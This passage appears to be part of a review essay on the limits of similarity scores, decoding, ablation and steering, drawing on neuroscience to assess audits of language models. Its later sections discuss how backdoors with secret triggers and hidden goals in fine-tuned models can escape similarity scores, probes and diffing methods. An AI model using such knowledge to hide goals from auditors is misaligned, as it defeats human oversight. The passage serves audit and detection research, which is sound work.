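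Guessing would identify the right model 5% of the time. With a few thousand judgments, the right model was identified less than 20% of the time, and with 100,000 it was still less than 50%. Accuracy levelled off just under 80%, even with 4.2 million judgments. Adding ten more networks lowered it to about 70%.

The measure was no better at identifying the true network's general type than at identifying the network itself, even though choosing between two architectures should be far easier than choosing among 30 networks. In the larger set, the winning network had the same type of training objective as the true network in 73.7% of simulations, and the same type of architecture, convolutional or transformer, in 70.3%.

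The errors also had a pattern, so running more simulations of the same kind would not correct them. One network, a version of CLIP trained to match images with captions, often ranked first on data from other networks. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data.

### Why fitting improves prediction and harms recovery

An invented example shows the problem. Four objects, a red ball, a blue ball, a red cube and a blue cube, differ in colour and shape. Network A gives shape three times the weight of colour, and network B does the reverse:

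| Pair differs in | Squared distance in A | Squared distance in B | B after fitting to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Shape only | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the data come from A. If the features are not reweighted, A's RDM correlates perfectly with the data and B's correlates at −0.32, so A is easy to identify as the source. If the researcher may reweight the features, B can divide its colour feature by three and multiply its shape feature by three. Both models then predict the data perfectly. If the data were noisy, which model fit better would depend on chance.

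The 20 vision networks show the same trade-off. Before fitting, they correctly predicted 43% of the human judgments on average, with a gap of 17 percentage points between the best and worst networks. After fitting, the average rose to 55% and the gap shrank to 9 points. Testing the fitted networks on new pictures doesn't solve this, because they make similar predictions about those pictures too.

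A network can lose to a rival on data it generated itself. Before generating the data, the network had adapted to millions of human judgments, which may have changed its geometry a lot. In the comparison, it has to relearn that change from a smaller set of noisy answers, and the fitting procedure penalises large departures from the original features. A rival whose features were already close to human judgments has less to learn. Avitan and Golan's analysis supports this explanation, because the networks that had changed most in adapting to human judgments were the hardest to recover. Networks with more effective dimensions after fitting were also harder to recover.

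The number of fitted parameters can't be the whole explanation. When Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 features, so that every W was the same size, model recovery did not improve. Restricting W further, for example by letting it reweight features but not mix them, made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's responses.

Some fitting should still be allowed. In another simulation by Schütt and colleagues, analyses that didn't account for how voxels average neural activity systematically chose the wrong layer of AlexNet. Allowing a few parameters for the averaging helped identify the right one. Those parameters describe the scanner, whereas the million entries of W can change what the network represents as similar, which is what the comparison is supposed to test.

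Avitan and Golan studied only judgments and note that the trade-off could be milder or worse with neural recordings. They recommend choosing pictures for which the candidate models make different predictions, and running a recovery test with realistic noise before trusting a ranking. The recovery test requires no new recordings.

### The same job with a different geometry

A measure can also make the opposite mistake and score two systems as different when they do the same job. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four units. The stimulus is a direction x on a circle, and each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction:

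hᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x).

Here wᵢ is an arrow of length 1 that points in the preferred direction. The four arrows are 90° apart, and an offset φ turns all of them together. For φ = 0 and φ = 45°, the responses to four test stimuli are as follows:

| Stimulus | Responses at φ = 0 | Responses at φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
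| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

At φ = 0, each stimulus activates one unit, and the dot product between any two different stimuli is 0. At φ = 45°, each stimulus activates two units and shares one of them with each neighbouring stimulus, so the dot product between neighbours is 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. The dot product between opposite stimuli is still 0. In general, the dot product between neighbours is sin φ · cos φ.

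Both versions encode the direction perfectly. The units come in opposite pairs, and the response of one minus the response of its opposite gives the stimulus's coordinate along their shared axis. Two perpendicular axes are enough to locate any point on the circle, so

x = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + h₄w₄

for every φ. The readout weights are the arrows themselves, which turn along with the units. Yet the CKA between the two versions, computed on these four stimuli, is 0.82 instead of 1. A correlation between their RDMs doesn't even exist, because at φ = 0 all six distances are equal.

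CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances can depend on φ, even though rotating the activity patterns doesn't change either measure. Turning the preferred directions doesn't simply rotate the activity patterns, because the units cut off negative values and φ determines which values they cut off.

The two versions are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If a system must be especially accurate near the vertical, for example, the offset may matter.

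The effect shrinks as units are added. With n units (n a multiple of four) that each respond to half the circle, the similarity of two stimuli varies with φ by at most

(2/n) · tan(π/n),

which is 0.5 for four units but only 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for sixteen. Large networks aren't necessarily safe, however. In some of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's simulations, training made 15 units line up along four directions, or a penalty on activity silenced all but four, and the effect returned.

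The effect also appeared in networks trained on images. The researchers trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of a handwritten character. CKA between two networks fell steadily as the difference between their offsets grew (r = −0.91), but reconstruction error had no clear relation to the offset (r = 0.03). The geometries of standard vision models also changed as the image rotated, but the researchers don't claim that those versions are functionally equivalent.

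A model can also predict people's choices about equally well in two settings but match the geometry of their judgments much better in one. In *Geometry matters*, Torbati, Gaebler and colleagues (2025) examined a face-recognition network trained on people's odd-one-out choices. It predicted choices about still and rotating faces almost equally well, with noise-corrected scores of 0.72 and 0.69. But on a measure of local geometry, its correlation with human judgments was 0.63 for still faces and 0.33 for rotating ones.

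### What a score near 1 guarantees

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how little a high similarity score requires. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their score against recordings from monkeys. Along the way, they checked whether a decoder could read the variables of the monkeys' task from the adjusted numbers.

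In one experiment, a monkey had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a field of dots, depending on a cue. Data optimised for CKA scored near 1, but a decoder could not read the cue from them as well as from the neurons. Linear regression without cross-validation had the same problem, and adding cross-validation and a penalty on large weights did not always fix it.

Cloos and colleagues also found no general threshold for a good score. They compared CKA with angular Procrustes, which rotates one system's responses to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining angle. They rescaled this angle so that 1 means identical. A Procrustes score of 0.5 could be good for one dataset, while another required more than 0.8 before the optimised data contained most of the task information. For a single dataset, the score needed ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1, depending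 on the measure.

CKA can miss task information because it depends mostly on the directions in which activity varies most. Suppose noise replaces the activity along one principal component, a direction with variance λₖ, and leaves the rest alone. The scores against the original are then approximately

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²

Procrustes ≈ 1 − (2/π) · arccos(1 − λₖ / Σλᵢ).

When two components account for 90% and 10% of the variance, removing the smaller one leaves CKA at 0.99 but lowers Procrustes to 0.71. If the smaller component carries the cue, losing the cue barely changes CKA.

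The optimised numbers are artificial, and no ordinary training process aims at a high CKA. They show only what can happen with this score, much as the planted pixels did for the mimic effect. Angular Procrustes, the more sensitive measure, also has a drawback. It gives 0.61 for the two versions of the four-unit ring, while CKA gives 0.82, so Procrustes exaggerates a difference that doesn't affect the job.

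### Comparing two checkpoints of a model

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training. An auditor who compares the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning cannot safely conclude from a high similarity score that the model's behaviour stayed the same, or from a low score that it changed.

The two checkpoints can get a high score because the auditor's prompts don't reveal how they differ. For example, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the checkpoints may have nearly identical activations. Even with the right prompts, the change may be too small to lower the score much. If a behaviour depends on a component with 1% of the variance, replacing that component with noise leaves CKA at 0.99 or higher, as long as each of the other components has at least as much variance.

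Fine-tuning for ordinary tasks can leave scores high as well. *SliceFine* (2025) found that the final layer's CKA with the original network stayed high after training on two paraphrase tasks but fell after training on a sentiment task and a grammar task, especially when more of the network was trained. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared four versions of a robot-control model, each fine-tuned on a different set of tasks. Halfway through the network, the cosine similarity of their average activations was at least 0.998.

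Low similarity is also hard to interpret. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) tracked the shape of four language models' activation patterns during fine-tuning. In three models, the activations reorganised substantially while the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed around 2–3%. In the fourth, the refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%. A finer test showed that the models' next-word probabilities had changed during fine-tuning, so whether behaviour appears unchanged depends partly on how finely it is measured.

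The best evidence for similarity scores comes from varying prompts rather than checkpoints. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gave 17 models different system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's message, and used CKA to measure how deep into each network the effect reached. Models with deeper changes also gave more varied answers (ρ = 0.76). CKA and Procrustes agreed almost perfectly there, which suggests that the differences between the two measures matter less for ordinary changes than for optimised noise.

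The relation looks weaker among checkpoints. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared further-trained versions of the language model Llama-3-8B with the original. Versions that had moved further from the original tended to predict held-out text somewhat worse, but the correlation was only 0.35, too weak to infer much about any particular checkpoint.

Auditors could use similarity scores more modestly, to find the layers that changed most. A sample report in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) does this with CKA on 150 prompts and finds the largest change in the third-to-last layer. The pattern across layers was almost the same with paraphrased prompts and in repeated fine-tuning runs (r = 0.99 for both). The report labels the finding as correlational, and a second study supports that caution. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance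 in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on sentiment, translation and question answering. They estimated which components drove performance on each task, and confirmed that disrupting these components' connections did more damage than disrupting random connections. The layers with most of these components were largely not the layers that had changed most.

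An auditor usually wants to know what changed, and a single score can't show that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates similarity measures from model diffing, which looks for the specific features or circuits that training added or changed. For example, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) takes the average difference between two models' activations and translates it into words. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that fine-tuning made more likely, and can detect hidden objectives even from text unrelated to them.

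Model diffing needs recovery tests too. One method trains a shared dictionary of features on the two checkpoints being compared and looks for features that only one of them uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some apparent differences can come from how the dictionary was trained. In a toy model where the shared and exclusive features were known, one difference between the two kinds appeared with a small dictionary but not in another test with a larger dictionary and fewer true features.

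*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several diffing methods on backdoors planted in a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produced ranked lists of words that should describe the change. The best method compared the models' weights and translated the differences into words. In 11 of 12 settings, at least one of its top ten words named the backdoor. Comparisons of activations or output probabilities worked on ordinary backdoors but often failed when training had also kept the model close to the original on prompts without the trigger. Other changes hid the backdoor from the weight comparison, and no single method withstood every change tested.

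For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent successes were false. In one, the method had listed refusal words for a model with a backdoor for harmful requests. In the other, a search for the trigger ranked it first or second in some backdoored models, but just as high in the controls, where it triggered nothing. The search had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognize during fine-tuning. An auditor who compared the suspect model only with its original would have counted both results as detections.

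## Does a clear signal mean the system uses the information?

Some of Petrowitsch and colleagues' control models had learned to recognise a trigger phrase. The models' activations contained information about the phrase, but that information did not affect their answers.

If a probe can detect from a language model's activations whether the model is being tested, an auditor can conclude only that the information is readable. A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so its answers would change if the information were missing. An even stronger claim is that the component carrying the information has a particular role, such as making the model more cautious. The strongest claim describes a mechanism, meaning how this component and others depend on one another to produce the cautious answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*,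 argue that each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and that neuroscientists have spent decades learning to distinguish these claims.

### What a classifier finds in the brain

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise an inference they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. Its defenders argue that most decoders are linear and that a neuron can also add up weighted inputs, so the rest of the brain should be able to read whatever a linear classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

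Their main example is the orientation of lines. V1 contains columns of neurons that prefer particular orientations, but a typical fMRI voxel is larger than a column and should blur them together. Classifiers can still decode orientation from V1 very well. They may rely on an uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in V1's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. Researchers don't know what signal the classifiers use, even though they understand V1 well.

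Decoding accuracy is also a poor guide to where the brain processes something. In one study, a classifier decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most neurons in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. A classifier can also miss information that a region represents strongly. Single-neuron recordings show that some face-selective regions in monkeys strongly represent the identity of the face the animal is seeing, but a classifier could not decode identity from fMRI scans of the same regions.

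One way to narrow down which decodable signals the brain uses is to check whether they predict behaviour. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested this in two sets of fMRI scans, each from 15 people. At every location in the scans, they trained a classifier to separate two categories of pictures and measured how far the brain's response to each picture lay from the classifier's boundary. If the brain uses a similar boundary, pictures far from it should be easy to categorise. The researchers therefore had 50 other people per task sort the pictures as fast as they could, and looked for locations where greater distance from the boundary went with faster sorting.

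| Distinction | Voxels where it was decodable | Voxels where distance predicted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first set | 11,745 | 6,410 |
| Animate or inanimate, second set | 8,824 | 2,015 |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |

The counts on the right come entirely from the animate pictures and the faces. For inanimate pictures and bodies, distance did not predict speed anywhere. But people can sort those pictures, so their brains must use some information about them that the test missed. The test can also produce false positives, because a region may carry information that the brain doesn't use but that correlates with information it does use. Grootswagers and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish a causal link.

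### Silencing a part of the brain

Intervening directly on the neural response is a firmer test of use. In a 1990 experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons in area MT that responded most strongly to one direction of motion. This biased reports of the perceived motion towards that direction.

An intervention can still mislead researchers about what a brain region does. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) studied zebra finches, which sing a learned courtship song. A brain area called HVC controls the song's timing, and another, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC. When the researchers injected Nif with a drug that silences neurons, the birds' songs lost their normal structure within about 20 minutes and resembled the babbling of young birds. Injections just above Nif had no effect. These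 results seem to show that Nif helps to produce the song.

But when the birds resumed singing two days after Nif was permanently destroyed on both sides of the brain, their songs were much the same as before. They hadn't sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song by practising.

To find out what happened in those two days, the team destroyed Nif on one side in other birds while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped sharply and some of the first songs were badly degraded, but both recovered over the next hours and days. HVC apparently needs Nif's input to keep its neurons active enough, and adjusts when that input disappears permanently. Otchy and colleagues call such a role permissive, because the behaviour needs the area's activity but no information from it. An area with an instructive role supplies information or computation that the behaviour depends on. Silencing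 disrupts the behaviour in either case. In rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, the team also found that silencing motor cortex disrupted the skill but permanent lesions did not.

Permanent lesions can mislead too. *Methods matter*, a review of these techniques, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger rapid eye movements in monkeys. Destroying either one causes only temporary problems, but destroying both causes lasting ones. A researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither was needed. Animals can also recover from damage inside an essential area. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted the inhibitory neurons of HVC in finches. By the tenth day the birds' songs no longer resembled the originals, but the songs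 later recovered.

Working out how parts depend on each other therefore takes several interventions. Hu and colleagues give the example of a 2016 experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in an area on each side of the brain predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to its normal course, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the wait. Together, the results suggest that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

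### Two features learned equally well

In a brain, researchers rarely know which information the system uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built networks in which they did know. Each network received 32 zeros and ones and had to answer two questions about them. The easy question was the value of a single input, A. The hard question was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

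f_easy = A

f_hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2.

The remaining inputs were noise. After training, the networks computed both outputs perfectly for new inputs. Each feature determined one output, so both features had the same role in the task.

The researchers then measured how strongly the last layer before the outputs represented each feature. They predicted the layer's activations φ from the feature's value with a linear regression and computed the share of variance explained,

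R² = 1 − Σ‖φ − φ̂‖² / Σ‖φ‖²,

where φ̂ is the prediction and the average activation has been subtracted from φ. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation Biases*, a later paper by the same group.

The gap between easy and hard features arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also compute the hard feature in several ways, each of which leaves different intermediate results in the activations. When the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

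Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, features that the model had to report earlier in its output tended to be stronger. But the pattern has exceptions, such as one type of image network that represented shape more strongly than colour even though it had learned colour first.

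A rough calculation shows how this affects an RDM. With the figures above, two inputs that differ only in the easy feature are ten times as far apart, in squared distance, as two that differ only in the hard one. Ignoring the rest of the variance, and assuming many inputs in which the two features are balanced and independent, the network's squared distances would correlate with those of a network that computes only the easy feature at

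10 / √(10² + 1²) = 0.995.

The network's correlation with one that computes only the hard feature would be 1/√101 = 0.10. RSA would make the network look almost identical to one that computes only the easy feature and so can do only half of its job.

Lampinen and colleagues found this kind of distortion in the trained networks. Some networks that computed the same two hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones. This distortion also affects noise ceilings. If two brains compute the same thing in incompatible patterns, their disagreement counts as noise, so a model could reach the ceiling without doing that computation.

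Other common analyses also favour the strong feature. When the researchers kept only the layer's top two principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but was at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. SAEs may have the same weakness, since they are trained to reconstruct as much of the variance as possible, but the researchers did not test this.

They did test whether the networks used the features. For each feature, they took the difference between the average patterns with and without it, and added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. They could flip the network's answer to either question for every input without changing the other answer, except when they pushed extremely hard along the hard feature's direction. The hard feature's faint signal therefore fully controlled one of the network's two answers. It also needed a much smaller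 push than the strong signal, because a tenfold difference in variance means that its two states are only about a third as far apart (1/√10 = 0.32).

The strength of a representation can still affect later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the same layer to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature.

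*Representation Biases* also gives the more extreme example of homomorphic encryption, a way to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step uses the information, but no simple probe could read it, so a system can use information without representing it in a readable form. But a trained network is unlikely to work this way, because the method is too slow for many practical uses.

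### Probes and ablation in language models

Conversely, language models often contain readable information that they don't need. Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models encoded linguistic properties that were irrelevant to their training task. In the experiment with the 32 inputs, a probe could read the easy feature even from an untrained network, with at least 98% accuracy.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares what a probe reads with what drives a model's answer. The researchers split the activations just before a true-or-false answer into SAE features. They ranked these features by how much the probe relied on them, and separately by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Many of the features the probe relied on had little effect on the answer.

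A model can also fail to report information that its activations contain. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's activations while it processed a short list of sentences, then asked it where the disturbance was. A probe could recover the location even when the model's answer was wrong.

To test use directly, a researcher can erase the information. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a method called amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. The researcher trains a linear probe with weights w and removes the part of each activation that lies along w:

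h → h − (w·h)w / ‖w‖².

The researcher then trains another probe on what remains and repeats the procedure until linear probes no longer find the property. If the model's predictions stay the same, it probably wasn't using the property in a linear form. Elazar and colleagues used this method and found that a probe's accuracy did not necessarily track how important the property was to the model. But erasure also removes any other property that lies along the same directions, so a change in the predictions doesn't show which property the model was using.

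Researchers can also ablate a whole component by removing its output or replacing it with something uninformative. In language models, this runs into a problem similar to the one with the monkeys' eye movements. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with missing parts.

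Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small language model. They replaced a head's output with its output on a different text and looked at the logit, the score the model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. They compared the total change in the logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

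self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect.

For example, if a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the right word, removing that contribution should lower the logit by 2.0. If the logit falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up for the other 1.5. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair for many heads, especially in later layers. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied from one text to another.

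A finch's brain takes days to adjust to the loss of Nif, but a language model compensates at once, without any change to its weights. Ablating an important head can therefore make it look nearly useless. Ablation can also exaggerate a component's role, as silencing Nif did, if later layers depend only on its output staying within a normal range.

### What steering can and cannot show

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, as in the experiment that changed a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". If the output changes as predicted, the direction can influence behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering as separate tests, because a readable representation may be epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the output.

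The two tests can give different results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on images as well as text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes found information about spatial position in both. Pushing along a single direction had a clear, spatially selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL the effect was −7.3 points, which was not significantly different from zero, and pushing along 16 directions at once did not produce a selective effect either. BAGEL could still be using the information in another form.

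Even when steering works, a strong intervention may have created an effect that the direction doesn't have at its normal strength. It may also have overwhelmed other mechanisms that normally contribute, leading the researcher to mistake one cause for the only one. Different steering vectors can also have the same effect on behaviour, so success doesn't identify a unique internal representation.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) proposes the stricter test of checking whether later steps use the edited value. Suppose a model has a running total of 7 and is about to add 5. If steering makes it state the total as 9 and it then arrives at 14, it has computed with the new value. If it arrives at 12, the steering changed what the model wrote but not the number it was working with.

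The effect of steering also depends on the input and the path. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tries to explain why the same intervention works on some inputs and not on others, and concludes that the effect is only partly predictable. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering along the representation's own shape moves the model's output smoothly from one state to another. If a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, for example, a straight push from Monday towards Thursday would cut across the middle, where the activations might not correspond to any day.

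### An order for the inferences

Hu and colleagues turn these distinctions into five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study (a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a whole population) as a hypothesis.
2. Separate information that a system represents from information that its computations use.
3. Separate the finding that a component matters from a claim about what it does.
4. Separate the roles of individual components from the way they are organised.
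5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the choice made at the start.

They add that every inference depends on how the researcher took the measurements. The principles follow a logical order, but a study doesn't have to cover all of them or follow that order, and it can return to earlier ones later.

The first and last principles matter for anyone who uses SAEs. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs trained separately on the same activations found different individual features, but the features covered reproducible subspaces. An auditor who reports that a particular feature drives a behaviour might not find that feature again with another SAE, so a claim about the subspace would be safer.

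For the third principle, they recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting where, when and how an intervention will have an effect, and what it should leave unchanged. This would have helped with Nif, because if Nif had supplied the song's content, HVC could not have recovered the song without it.

The paper illustrates its principles with published studies but doesn't apply them all to a single case. It also sets no standard for how much evidence is enough at each step or when to stop returning to earlier steps. Its aim is scientific discovery, where researchers can revise an explanation for years, but an auditor may have to decide within weeks whether a model is safe to release.

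### Faint and strong signals in an audit

A faint signal doesn't show that a goal is unimportant. A hidden goal could easily have the properties that made features' signals weaker in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues. The model might learn the goal late, during fine-tuning, from a small share of the examples, and the goal might apply only under complicated conditions. An auditor who looks at the top principal components or the most active SAE features could miss it.

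This is an extrapolation from small networks, and there is some evidence against it. Narrow fine-tuning can leave clearly readable traces in the difference between a model's activations before and after the training, possibly because the subtraction removes the strong features that both versions share. The comparison helps only if the auditor has a version of the model from before it acquired the goal.

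A strong signal also does not show that a goal drives behaviour. A feature labelled "deception" may be highly active because the model is summarising a fraud trial. To claim that the feature drives the model's answers, the auditor needs to change it and show that the suspicious behaviour changes while unrelated behaviour does not. The same test is needed when developers steer a model's representation of being tested, because steering that makes the model behave worse may only have damaged its general caution.

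If removing a component has no effect, a backup may have taken over. The number of tests needed to check for backups grows quickly, because 100 components form 4,950 pairs and a model might have more than one backup for the same function.

Interventions also can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to test. As *Representation Biases* points out, researchers usually choose their targets with the same tools that favour strong signals. The paper recommends describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for the representations behind each part of it. In the network with two outputs, the easy feature clearly can't explain the second output, so something else must. An auditor looking for a hidden goal may not have such a clue, because the model may not yet have shown the behaviour that would need explaining.

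## What does the method report when there is nothing to find?

An auditor who has no idea what a model might be hiding has to search widely, and a wide search tends to produce apparent findings whether or not there is anything to find. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) is a famous example from neuroscience. The researchers put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

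In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues report that the salmon saw 48 photographs in ten-second blocks with rests in between. The analysis tested every voxel for a difference between photographs and rest (not between one emotion and another, as some retellings say). At a threshold of p < 0.001, a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller region in its spinal column responded to the photographs.

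### Ten thousand tests

A typical fMRI volume has 130,000 voxels. Even if none of them responds to anything, about 130 will pass a significance threshold of 0.001 by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests in their scan of a dead salmon, the active voxels disappeared, even at an error rate five times the usual one. All the major software packages already offered such corrections, but 26% of the relevant papers in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 did not report using one.

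The same arithmetic applies to an SAE. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 features and a set of transcripts labelled deceptive or honest, and tests each feature for a correlation with the label. If no feature has anything to do with deception, a 5% threshold still produces

10,000 × 0.05 = 500

false hits on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005.

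This keeps the chance of even one false hit at or below 5%, but it also makes real features harder to find. With 100 transcripts, a feature's correlation with the label would have to reach about 0.44 to pass, instead of 0.20. With 1,000 transcripts, 0.14 would be enough.

A more lenient approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among the features that pass. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

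p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k · q / m,

and accepts the first k features, where q is the tolerated rate. With 10,000 features and q = 0.1, the auditor can accept 50 features if the fiftieth p-value is at most 0.0005.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used decoys to control the false discovery rate. The experiment used labelled film reviews and the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Each feature got a decoy that correlates with the other features as the original does but has no link of its own to the label. A feature passed if it predicted the label better than its decoy by a large enough margin. With the false discovery rate controlled at 10%, 129 features passed. A feature with a weak but real signal can fail a strict test, so this result doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious. The test also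 can't show that the model uses the 129 features that passed.

### Choosing data by the effect

Correcting for the number of tests helps an auditor decide which features to accept as real, but it doesn't make the measured strength of those features accurate. Features that pass a threshold tend to be ones that noise made look stronger. An analysis is circular if the researcher chooses data because they show an effect and then measures the effect in the same data.

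Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed how large the distortion can be in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scanning runs, the researchers selected the voxels in inferior temporal cortex whose responses differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones, which looks like a proper test even though the even runs had already been used to select the voxels. The classifier identified both the object's category and the person's task with over 90% accuracy.

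The analysis gave equally good results on random numbers. The selection step had already used the test runs, so it kept voxels that by chance behaved consistently in both halves of the data. When voxels were selected without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75% and remained significant. Nothing in the original analysis indicated that only one of its two findings would hold up.

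Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They don't think all these papers' main claims are wrong, since the distortion may be small or affect only a side result.

Other researchers noticed the problem because some published correlations looked too high to be true. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, estimated that personality scales have a reliability of at most about 0.8 and voxel measurements about 0.7. Even a perfect relation between the two should then produce an observed correlation of only

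√(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75.

Papers reported correlations such as 0.88 and 0.96 between brain activity and personality measures. Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 articles had been calculated, and got answers for 53. In 28 of those, the researchers had picked voxels because they correlated with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

Vul and colleagues simulated ten people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, and still found very high correlations. With only ten people, a correlation has to exceed 0.7 to pass a threshold of p < 0.01, so every voxel that passes appears strongly correlated. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a set whose prices correlated with the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, at −0.87.

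One remedy is to select voxels with half of the data and measure the effect in the other half. An auditor can do the same with transcripts. If the auditor picks the best of 10,000 features on one set of transcripts, that feature's accuracy on the set almost certainly overstates its true accuracy, and the auditor can measure by how much only by testing the feature on new transcripts.

### Seventy analyses of one experiment

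Results can also depend on who does the analysis. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky choices. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. For three others only about 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, where an even split would be 50%.

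The teams' statistical maps agreed more than their yes-or-no answers did. *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists present images, notes that citations of the study tend to omit this. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams produced similar maps before applying any threshold, with average correlations within the group between 0.44 and 0.85. The teams disagreed much more visibly once they had to turn these maps into a yes or a no. Applying the same threshold and region definitions to all the maps did not remove the disagreement.

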